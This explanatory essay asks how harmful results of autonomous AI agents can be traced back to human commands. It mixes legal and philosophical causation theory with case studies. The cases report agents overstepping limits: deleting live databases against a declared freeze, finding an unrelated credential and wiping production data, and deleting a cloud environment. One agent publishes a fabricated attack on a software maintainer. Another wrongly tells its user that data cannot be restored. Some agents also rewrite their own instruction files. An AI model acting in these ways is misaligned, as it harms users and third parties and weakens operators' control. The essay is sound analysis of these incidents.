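# Tracing the results of autonomous AI systems back to human commands

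## What it takes to link a command to a result

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out many actions. A person gives it a command, which may be a detailed order or a broad standing goal, and the agent then edits files, sends messages or spends money with little further input. If something goes wrong, people want to know whether the command caused it, and courts need to know because a defendant who did not cause a harm is usually not liable for it. The cause can be hard to establish because the person who gave the command did not choose the agent's actions and may never have seen them.

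Suppose Nora, who rents a flat, connects an agent to her email account and types "clear my inbox". An hour later the inbox is empty. On Monday she finds out that one of the deleted messages was from her landlord, who had offered to renew her lease if she replied by Friday. Perhaps a few hundred small steps led from her command to the loss of that message, and Nora took none of them herself.

### From the command to the actions

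If Nora had asked a chatbot to draft a reply to her landlord, there would be little to trace. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the causal chain there as short and transparent: the user types a prompt, the model produces text, and the user decides whether to send it. An agent acts on its own output, so the user no longer makes that last decision, and the chain becomes long and branching.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, works. A program around the model first assembles a prompt from a system message, a list of tools, standing instructions, a note on permissions, further instructions from several files, a description of the agent's working folder and, last, the user's message. Each item has a rank, with system text above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. The model then produces either a final answer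 or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the agent reports back. When the prompt grows too long, the program replaces it with a shorter substitute, part of which is encrypted, so the later steps of a long job may rest on a condensed history that the user cannot read.

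The command is therefore a small part of what the model works from. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) makes this point about the company's own coding agent. Besides the prompt, the agent works from stored files and from memories, which it now saves automatically. When Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own use, they found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The company has since cut more than 80% of the standing instructions for its newer models and left more to the model's judgement. That may well improve the work, but it also leaves an investigator with fewer written rules to which an action might be traced.

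Nora's prompt might have included an instruction from the email company to delete advertising, or a memory from the spring, when she was flat-hunting and complained about mail from letting agents. The landlord's message also became part of the prompt when the agent opened it, and it may have used a letting agency's template with an "unsubscribe" link at the bottom. Any of these could have made the agent more likely to delete the message.

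So could luck, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Operators, the people or organisations that set an agent running and can change its instructions, can often turn this randomness down to zero, so that the model always takes the likeliest token. Even then, the same prompt can give different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. The number of requests the server processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and the order can change the total because computers round as they add. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the sums, though nearly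 all commercial services had not done so when the lab wrote.

Small differences like these grow, because each action changes what the model reads next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, repeating each of 500 repair tasks ten times per set-up. Repeated runs diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair with the randomness set to zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so on more than a third of the tasks the same command led to both success and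 failure.

Using a stronger model does not reliably remove this variation between attempts. The strongest model in the experiment was fairly consistent in one of the two agent programs tested. In the other, with randomness set to zero, its success rate was 24.9 percentage points higher with five attempts than with one, the largest such gain of any set-up. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model, attempted one human-resources task three times with very different results, including a score of zero. Both studies measured task success, not harm. Still, if Nora repeats her command on a copy of the mailbox and the landlord's message survives, she learns very little about what happened the first time.

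### Three degrees of delegation

The more a command leaves open, the less of the result can be inferred from it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses three levels of autonomy in stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. At the lowest level, the user sets both the goal and the means by telling the system to make money by hacking. At the middle level, the user tells the system only to make money, and the system chooses hacking. At the highest level, the system also chooses the goal. It concludes that money would increase its influence and hacks the accounts without being asked.

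In Nora's case, "delete every message older than thirty days" would specify both the goal and the means, while "clear my inbox" would specify only the goal. At the highest level, she might ask for a summary of the morning's mail, and the agent might notice that the account was nearly full, make freeing space its own goal, and begin deleting messages.

There is no sharp line between the levels. Even the thirty-day order leaves the agent to decide whether "clear" means "delete" or "move out of sight", and what to do with a conversation that began in March and continued yesterday. Yao describes the middle level as one where the human controls the "what" and the agent the "how", and illustrates it with a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he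 slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had plainly set the goal of getting in, but his words did not settle whether he would accept paying to do so.

At the highest level of autonomy, the command is little more than switching the agent on. A person still did that, and one can still ask what would have happened if they hadn't.

### The but-for test and its repair

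Lawyers have a standard form of that question, the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test for factual causation in English-speaking criminal law and tort law, which covers civil claims for harm. Nora's command passes the test because, if she had typed nothing, the agent would have sat idle and the message would have stayed where it was.

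However, much depends on which alternative the command is compared with. A more careful user might have written "clear my inbox, but keep anything with a deadline". If the agent mistook the landlord's message for an advertisement, it might have deleted it under that wording too. If it would have, the command caused the loss but its carelessness did not. Courts occasionally, and inconsistently, make the same distinction, refusing liability where the harm did not depend on the aspect of the act that made it culpable.

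In a variant of this case, Nora's email provider also runs a rule at midnight that deletes whatever its filter has marked as advertising, and the filter had marked the landlord's message. The agent deleted it at six in the evening. Without the command, the message would still have been gone by midnight, so under the but-for test the command did not cause the loss. Without the rule, the agent would still have deleted the message, so the rule did not cause the loss either, and the test identifies no cause.

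*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from a story philosophers use to illustrate this pattern. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet everyone wants to call her throw the cause. In 2001, Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition that keeps the but-for question but lets the investigator hold other facts fixed while asking it. The 2015 paper simplifies this definition and allows those facts to be fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle survives. No choice of fixed facts makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw.

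The same reasoning works for the inbox, and a little notation makes the steps explicit. Let each variable be 1 for yes and 0 for no: *C* for the command, *A* for the agent deleting the message, *R* for the midnight rule being in force, *D* for the rule deleting the message, and *L* for the loss. Three equations describe the mailbox:

- *A* = *C*
- *D* = 1 if *R* = 1 and *A* = 0, and otherwise 0
- *L* = 1 if *A* = 1 or *D* = 1, and otherwise 0

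The actual values were 1 for *C*, *R*, *A* and *L*, and 0 for *D*. Setting *C* to 0 raises *D* to 1 and leaves *L* at 1, so the command fails the but-for test. With *D* frozen at 0, setting *C* to 0 brings *L* down to 0, so the command was a cause. Setting *R* to 0 doesn't bring *L* down to 0, whichever other variables are frozen. Under the 2015 definition, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome when three conditions hold: *X* = *x* and the outcome both happened; changing *X* would have removed the outcome with some set of other variables (possibly none) held at their actual values; and *X* contains no superfluous variables.

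The frozen situation is artificial, since a working midnight rule would have deleted the message anyway. Freezing serves only to isolate how the message was lost, so investigators must establish which process deleted it and when. A log, the stored record of an agent's inputs, reasoning text and actions, can show this.

If both deletions had taken effect at the same instant, neither would have pre-empted the other. Halpern gives the similar example of a forest fire that a dropped match and a bolt of lightning were each enough to start. Under the 2015 definition, the match and the lightning together are the cause and each is only part of it, whereas earlier versions counted each as a cause by itself. When two culpable people each do enough to produce a harm, courts generally hold both liable. When one act pre-empts another, as Suzy's did, they hold only the first actor liable.

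Linking a command to a result is harder when two layers of the prompt ask for the same thing. Suppose the email company's standing instruction already told the agent to delete messages like the landlord's, and Nora's command told it the same. Both texts are in the log, but the log doesn't show which one led the model to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) discusses a military version. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer, advance. The philosopher David Lewis suggested varying each order while holding the other fixed. The soldiers do something else if the major's order changes, but not if the sergeant's does. With an agent, one can actually carry out this test by running the model again from a chosen point in the log with one input changed, which is called resampling.

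The definition is not settled. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still uses the 2015 version but lists several later refinements, including a 2025 extension to nondeterministic models. Every verdict also depends on the model. If the equations above left out *A* and *D*, the command and the midnight rule would be indistinguishable. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, counts this dependence on the model as an advantage because it moves the dispute to the right question, namely which model better describes the world. That seems fair for a mail server, but it is less reassuring for a language model, because nobody can yet write down its inner workings as a few equations.

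### Contribution, "the" cause and responsibility

Without the midnight rule, the command plainly contributed to the loss, but so did many other things. The message would have survived if the email company had made the agent ask before deleting, if the developer had trained the model to be more cautious, or if the landlord had phoned. All of these factors pass the but-for test, but hardly anyone would list them all when asked what caused the loss.

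Choosing one cause as "the" cause is a separate question that depends heavily on norms. In a stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone goes on holiday and their flowers die. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but many people count only the gardener's omission as a cause. Some philosophers conclude that a cause must depart from what is normal or expected. Lewis held that both omissions are causes, but that the Queen's is not worth mentioning. On either view, two people can agree on every line of Nora's log and still disagree about "the" cause, because one thinks agents should always ask before deleting and the other thinks users should say what they mean.

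Responsibility is a separate question, for which Halpern gives two measures from earlier work with the computer scientist Hana Chockler. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that person's act alone. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes have to change first, so each supporter has degree 1/6. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should have expected to bear, given what they knew or ought to have known. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

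On this scale, Nora's command can have responsibility 1 while her blame is slight, because she had no reason to expect a lease to disappear along with the newsletters. If she had watched the agent delete important mail the week before, she would be more to blame, but the causal link would be the same. The law similarly separates cause in fact from "proximate" cause, the closeness of connection that liability requires. At that second stage, a later free act by someone else can count as an intervening cause and break the chain of causation. The causal account can also be complete without any person meeting the conditions for being responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

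### Not knowing the link, and there being none to know

Often a command did lead to the result, but the evidence is missing. If Nora's agent kept no log, it may be impossible to tell whether the agent or the midnight rule removed the message. Halpern distinguishes uncertainty about what happened from uncertainty about how the system works, such as how the model responds to the word "clear". Better records help with the first kind, and repeated experiments help with the second. Sometimes complete evidence rules out a link, as when the log shows that the rule deleted the message the night before Nora typed anything.

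The situation is stranger when chance is involved. Lewis imagined a bomb triggered by a Geiger counter, with a dial that sets how likely it is to go off. Someone turns the dial up and the bomb explodes. It might have exploded anyway, though this would have been very unlikely. Lewis therefore loosened the requirement so that an act counts as a cause if the outcome would have been much less likely without it. Suppose that in a hundred resampled runs "clear my inbox" leads to the deletion of the landlord's message sixty times, and "tidy my inbox" five times. On the looser account, the wording was a cause. The runs do not establish whether "tidy" would have saved the message on that particular evening.

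More runs would not help, because the probabilities that a model assigns under each prompt do not determine what it would have written under a different prompt with the same random draws. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) makes this point precise. For example, suppose the chance of deletion is one half under either wording, and the software decides by drawing a number between 0 and 1. One version deletes the message whenever the number is below 0.5. Another deletes below 0.5 for "clear" and above 0.5 for "tidy". Resampling cannot distinguish the two versions, because both delete half the time under each wording. But if "clear" led to a deletion, "tidy" would also have led to it in the first version and would have left the message in place in the second.

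Software draws the tokens, so an operator can record part of what is missing. Chatzi and colleagues add a random number to the logarithm of each candidate token's probability, choose the token with the highest total, and store the state of the random number generator at each step. An operator can then change the prompt, replay the same random numbers and get a single answer.

That answer may still mean little. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene a lion approaches, and option 2 is to face it. A method that favours the token the agent chose before will predict that an agent that was careful with the bear will be reckless with the lion. They propose asking first what kind of action the agent would take, cautious or courageous, and then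 which of the available options fits. For Nora, the question would become whether the agent would still have deleted mail without checking. This is more useful, but the answer now depends partly on how the investigator sorts actions into kinds.

If the operator could have stored the random numbers but did not, there is a fact about what would have happened to the message under "tidy", but Nora does not know it. If the draw came from a physically random process, there may be no such fact. In both cases, the difference between deletion rates of 60% and 5% is a fact about the agent that she can measure.

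## An agent attacks a software maintainer and nobody can show who ordered it

In February 2026 an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used piece of free software. Unlike Nora, who knows what she typed, Shambaugh did not know what command lay behind the attack or who had given it. He investigated in public over the following days and made a lot of progress using outside evidence such as timestamps and writing style, but he never got the agent's log.

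The software is matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers were struggling with a surge of poor AI-written contributions, so they accepted new code only if a human involved in the contribution could show that they understood it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) calls it routine that he closed a proposed change from an account named MJ Rathbun. The change would have replaced one function with a faster equivalent. Shambaugh had found the speed-up himself and left it as an exercise for newcomers, although describing it took him longer than making the change would have.

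The account responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post attributed the rejection to ego and fear of competition, called it discrimination, and presented invented details as fact. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the agent's steps: search Shambaugh's record, find seven or more speed improvements of his own that the project had accepted, write a "scathing" article, publish it, and link to it under the closed proposal. The list is detailed enough to include a web address that the agent first posted in the wrong format, but it mentions no instruction from a person. This is weak evidence that nobody gave one, because the agent wrote the list for readers and had no need to make it complete. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates an apology from the agent to the same day.

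Shambaugh asked for help working out the account's habits, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet of its activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work. Using a fuller version of these data, Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into that period.

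### What the operator says the commands were

The agent kept running for six days after the attack before its operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reproduces much of the operator's statement. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The main command was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told the agent to set itself reminders to check for mentions and respond to them. It was to blog often about its work so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

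After that, the operator says, most messages were a few words long, such as "what code did you fix?" or "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the usual reply was "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it in advance, and says that the only reaction to the backlash was to tell the agent to "act more professional". But between the two denials, the operator writes, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is almost certainly missing, but as written, the only human witness contradicts both denials.

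If the account is true, the commands still helped cause the result. The agent would have had no code rejected without the command to fix bugs, and no website to publish on without the command to blog. "You respond, dont ask me" removed the point at which a person might have read the draft, though an operator this uninterested might have approved it anyway. The first two commands therefore pass the but-for test and the third may, but none of them mentions Shambaugh or an attack.

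The operator also shared the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) explains that OpenClaw, the free agent software Rathbun ran on, loads such files into the model's prompt at every session. Rathbun's file opened by telling the agent that it was important and "a scientific programming God!" It told the agent to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. It also said "Don't stand down" and told the agent not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it. The file also contained a conflicting rule, "Don't be an asshole".

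Shambaugh was surprised by how tame the file is. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt designed to get round its safety training, but this file was a page of plain English. He later told Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he did not think the agent had gone far outside its limits. A model playing an opinionated programming god who stands up for itself will write what such people write online, which for some of them includes lashing out.

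### Shambaugh's explanations and his odds

Shambaugh sets out three explanations and splits the first in two. The odds are his own judgement.

| Explanation | Odds | Record that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without an order, and the operator had written the combative lines in SOUL.md | 75%, together with the next row | A dated history of SOUL.md that identifies who made each change |
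| The agent acted without an order, and had written the combative lines itself | (included above) | The same history, with the agent's memory files |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | Every message from the operator to the agent before the post |
| A human posed as an AI, writing the post by hand or with a chatbot | 5% | Logs from the operator's machine or a model provider that show the agent publishing the post |

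The evidence against a human posing as an AI is strong. The activity went on for 59 hours, longer than anyone stays at a keyboard, and the research and the two long posts appeared faster than a person could have produced them by hand. The posts also read like AI prose, while the operator's statement is rambling and has spelling mistakes. As evidence for a human posing as an AI, Shambaugh notes that no such attack had happened before, and cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans masquerading as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where Rathbun had spent some time.

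*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) offers one way to tell humans from agents on that site. OpenClaw starts an agent at set intervals, so the paper measures how much the gaps between an account's posts vary by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. Gaps of exactly 30 minutes give 0, and gaps of 10, 10, 10 and 90 minutes give more than 1. The paper treats a value below 0.5 as a sign of an agent running on schedule and a value above 1 as a sign of human intervention.

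Irregular timing doesn't show that a human directed an agent's posts, although strictly regular timing does point to automation. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that no human posts on the minute, around the clock, for a week, but notes that an agent's timing can become irregular because someone mentioned the agent, a request failed or a laptop shut down. In the controlled experiment in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), agents ran every 20 minutes for a week, and the researchers restarted stalled sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. These restarts changed the agents' timing, but the researchers didn't dictate any of the posts.

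The regular timing of Rathbun's activity is good evidence that a program was running, but it does little to show that nobody gave the program an order, because a person can type one sentence between two scheduled runs. Shambaugh conceded to Weiss that someone could have steered the agent part of the time, though not all of it.

Much of Shambaugh's other evidence for an autonomous attack has the same weakness. The speed, the AI style and the factual errors would be just as likely if the operator had typed a single angry line and left the rest to the agent. Shambaugh favours an autonomous attack over a directed one by 75 to 20, and evidence that is equally likely under both doesn't change that ratio. His estimate has to rest on other evidence. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not fit a troll. Nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral. The agent wrote in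 comments on GitHub that corrective guidance came only after the incident, and the operator eventually came forward.

However, the operator waited six days, stayed anonymous and could have sent the agent messages throughout. Possible motives include attention and money. Somebody launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading, though Shambaugh thinks outsiders were probably cashing in. A reader signing as "ag" commented under one of Shambaugh's posts that the operator could have directed the attack without ordering one, by asking for an emotional response arguing against discrimination. That request is close to "respond how you want", so the two explanations are harder to separate than the odds imply. The choice between them depends largely on whether one believes the anonymous operator.

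### Who wrote "Don't stand down"?

If nobody ordered the attack, the combative lines in SOUL.md are the most likely link between a person and the result, provided that a person wrote them. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook, describes agents there as working within files that humans write, so a harmful post may reflect the operator's configuration rather than the agent's own initiative. But OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md also invites the agent to rewrite it, with the line "This file is yours to evolve."

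The operator blames the agent's rewriting of its instructions. In a passage that readers quoted on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the operator singles out the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator cannot say which model introduced or changed them, but assumes they appeared after Rathbun joined Moltbook.

Agents sometimes rewrite their files in this way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested OpenClaw agents in a Moltbook environment and found that how often they did so depended heavily on the model. Weaker models read the feed without changing their own files, while more advanced ones, especially MiniMax-M2.1, changed SOUL.md in response to what they read. Strong safety instructions at the start made these changes much rarer. Rathbun's operator switched between several models, so the agent's tendency to rewrite itself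 may have varied from day to day.

Still, the two disputed lines look as if a human typed them. The entry on free speech refers to the "1st ammendment", a misspelling that Shambaugh lists among the signs of a human voice. In the file as he prints it, "Don't stand down" is the only entry with curly apostrophes. He had noticed curly apostrophes in the operator's statement too, and took them as a sign of a word processor, while the agent's posts used straight ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a model can copy a misspelling or produce either kind of apostrophe, but it suggests that the operator wrote the lines that the operator attributes to drift.

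The file also included an instruction for the agent to inform the user of any change. If the agent obeyed, the operator should have known about the edits. If it didn't, the edits may have gone unnoticed. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator put in several lines, the agent edited and added others, and the operator monitored the outcome only loosely.

### Why the records do not settle it

OpenClaw keeps all its data on the user's own machine, with no central server, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). The operator, whose conduct is in question, therefore has any log of their own messages. Before anyone came forward, Shambaugh asked for the history of SOUL.md and suggested that the owner prove control of the agent by posting a secret key on one of its accounts. Such a key can show that someone runs the agent, but not that they are telling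 the truth about what they told it to do.

Shambaugh received one version of the file, with no history. The agent published a matching copy in one of its own posts, without the last several lines. That post may not be independent corroboration, because the operator had access to the same website and could have supplied both copies.

The companies whose models the agent used might have better evidence. The provider whose model wrote the attack would probably have received SOUL.md and any recent message from the operator as part of the prompt. But the operator switched between providers, so no single company had a complete record. An investigator would have to find the right company, persuade it to cooperate, and hope that it had kept the data. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the model as unidentified.

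A complete history of SOUL.md might not be enough either. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes another personal agent system with such a file, says that users, other agents and automated processes may all change it, and that the system cannot detect the resulting drift. An agent's memories can also preserve the effect of a deleted line. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment with an agent whose self-description called for careful, bounded reasoning. The experimenter changed the description to favour quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories under it, and then restored the original wording. The decisive style persisted, and the answers matched the restored description poorly. If Rathbun worked the same way, even the exact file in use at the time of the attack would not fully explain what the agent did.

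Resampling the agent's actions from the moment Shambaugh closed the proposal, with and without "Don't stand down" in the prompt, could at least measure how much that line mattered. This would require the agent's full prompt, memories and model, which nobody outside has.

The agent's own statements don't help show who ordered the attack. In one comment it wrote that its operator had told it not to waste tokens on arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh calls the comment confused and puts little weight on it. About its SOUL.md the agent wrote, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." It could hardly have given a more reliable account, because it started each session afresh and its files were its only record of earlier ones.

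A court could perhaps find the operator. Shambaugh told Weiss in March 2026 that this would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, another to Google, and perhaps further steps. He also said he did not consider the post libellous, so it isn't obvious what he would sue for.

No log or file history appears to have become public. Cyber Magazine's (2026) retelling of the case in September relied on the same apology and file. Participants on Hacker News mention an amateur attempt to identify the operator, which remains unconfirmed. The agent stopped being active on GitHub after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. In the March interview, Shambaugh still thought the operator's story "more probable than not".

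### Whether it matters which explanation is true

Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario doesn't matter, because personal harassment has become easy to produce, hard to trace and effective, whoever or whatever starts it. He argues that if an agent can attack someone by accident, a person could easily make one do so on purpose. For potential victims, he is largely right. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, and the damage to his reputation would have been the same with or without an order.

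For other purposes, it matters a good deal whether the operator ordered the attack. Shambaugh presents the case as the first in which a misaligned AI system carried out such an attack in the wild. But if the operator ordered it, the case is mainly one of a person misusing a tool that should have refused. Shambaugh wrote on Hacker News that an attack with minimal prompting would be "a worse scenario than someone intentionally steering the agent". "Ag" worries that vagueness on this point helps people who want to pass off deliberate abuse as an innocent error.

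The remedies differ too. The threat of being identified might deter people who order attacks, but it does much less about lines in a personality file that nobody meant to be harmful. If agents rewrite their own personalities, operators can make that file read-only or begin with stronger safety instructions. Ordered attacks would grow with the number of malicious operators, and unordered attacks with the number of unattended agents.

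The operator's blame also depends on the answer, though perhaps not entirely. Ordering an attack is worse than writing "Don't stand down" and paying little attention afterwards. But one Hacker News commenter argues that letting an agent with wide internet access rewrite its own instructions unsupervised is itself negligent. On that view, the operator is at fault even if the agent wrote every combative line.

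Shambaugh calls for rules on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and determining operators' liability, and wants platforms to have a duty to enforce them. The legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that when an AI system causes harm, the law must first establish which system did it, which is hard when agents can copy themselves, split and merge. Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues wrote in *Who Owns This Agent?* (May 2026) that there was still no reliable way to trace a harmful agent to the account that deployed it.

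Traceability would have given Shambaugh a name, and perhaps someone to sue or at least question, but not a record of what that person typed before the attack. A US Senate bill, S. 5051, goes somewhat further. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it calls for technical standards that would let people verify an agent's identity, registration and actions, and what its user has consented to delegate. Such records could show that Rathbun had permission to publish on its website. To show whether anyone told it to publish this post, they would also have to include the operator's messages and each change to SOUL.md, in a form that neither the operator nor the agent could alter.

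## Agents that destroy data their users wanted kept

Shambaugh could not connect a harmful result to a user. In four other incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent destroyed data or a running system that its users wanted to keep. Nobody disputes whose agent it was in these incidents, but people disagree about how a harmless command led to a deletion. They have blamed the user, the agent's access, the model's judgement and the product's design, and more than one of these explanations can be right.

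### A token that could delete everything

PocketOS makes booking software, mainly for car-rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Crane describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud host, Railway. It needed a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single delete request, which took nine seconds to remove the live database and the backups on the same volume.

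Crane doesn't quote the command, but he and Railway agree that nobody told the agent to delete a database. The agent could delete one anyway because the command didn't limit its permissions. A command is text in the model's prompt and affects the world only through what the model writes next, while a permission is a rule that another computer applies to each request it receives. PocketOS had created this token for adding and removing web addresses, but it gave authority over the whole Railway account. When the delete request arrived, Railway's server checked the token, found it valid and ran the deletion. It could not compare the request with Crane's command, because the request didn't contain the command. Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the server treated the agent as it would have treated a customer's automated script.

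Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes the same gap from the user's side. People authorise tasks, but agents carry them out one operation at a time, so a record might show 47 approvals without showing what they lead to. Prohibitions don't close the gap if they are only more text in the prompt. Crane had put safety rules in the project's configuration, and he concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

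Everyone agrees that the token was too powerful, but not on who was at fault. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that nothing warned him. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the easiest way to create a token through Railway's process gave it more access than the job required. That makes it hard to blame the user alone. Railway's dashboard also gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the older method that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that method.

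The data loss also turned out to be smaller than Crane first reported. About 30 hours after the deletion, he was rebuilding three months of bookings from payment records and calendars. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway later recovered the database from disaster-recovery copies it keeps elsewhere.

A narrower token, a confirmation step, a delay or an agent that stopped to ask would have saved the database. The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, calls the poorly supervised agent only one contributing factor. Crane's command was also a cause, but only in that the agent would not have been running without it. His account doesn't show whether the command's wording made deletion likely. He describes a single run, and in most runs of the same task the agent might have asked a question instead of deleting the data.

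### A freeze that existed only in words

Jason Lemkin's instructions, unlike Crane's command, explicitly forbade what the agent did. Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with an agent from the company Replit. According to SaaStr's account, he declared a freeze on all changes and gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still wiped a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Hackaday (2025) identifies the action as a "database push", a command that normally updates a database's structure to match a program's code.

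The freeze was part of the command and did not change the agent's permissions. At the time, Replit apps used one database for both testing and live customers, so an agent that could alter test data could also alter real data. SaaStr concedes that it never imagined the two shared a database, and says that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, largely accepted the criticism of the design, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and saying it should never have been possible (Fortune, 2025). Replit then separated the test and live databases and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

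Those remedies would have prevented the loss, but they don't explain why the agent ran a forbidden command. The model may have had the freeze instruction in its prompt and acted against it, or the instruction may have dropped out of the prompt after days of work. The agent later quoted a rule against making changes without permission and attributed it to a file called replit.md. The rule was therefore available when the agent answered Lemkin, but it may not have been in the prompt when the agent ran the push.

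The Stack, a technology news site, points to an error by Lemkin. He seems to have believed the agent when it told him that the data could not be restored, although Replit's introductory guide described a way to roll the database back. He eventually recovered the data. His error could have made the loss permanent, but it did not contribute to the deletion.

### Amazon's "user error"

In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour outage affected a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. GeekWire, which also covers Amazon's reply, quotes a senior AWS employee who said that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention, and who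 called the outcome "small but entirely foreseeable".

In its public reply, Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon also says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Among other safeguards, the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The reply doesn't include the engineers' command or state whether Kiro deleted the environment.

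The two sides nearly agree about the permissions. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) explains that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected because of a human mistake. flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a hostile blog post, argues that Amazon's reply confirms the core of the story while shifting the blame from the agent to a person. It also says that the command was to fix a bug in Cost Explorer. If so, this case closely resembles that of PocketOS, since in both an agent deleted something in order to repair something else.

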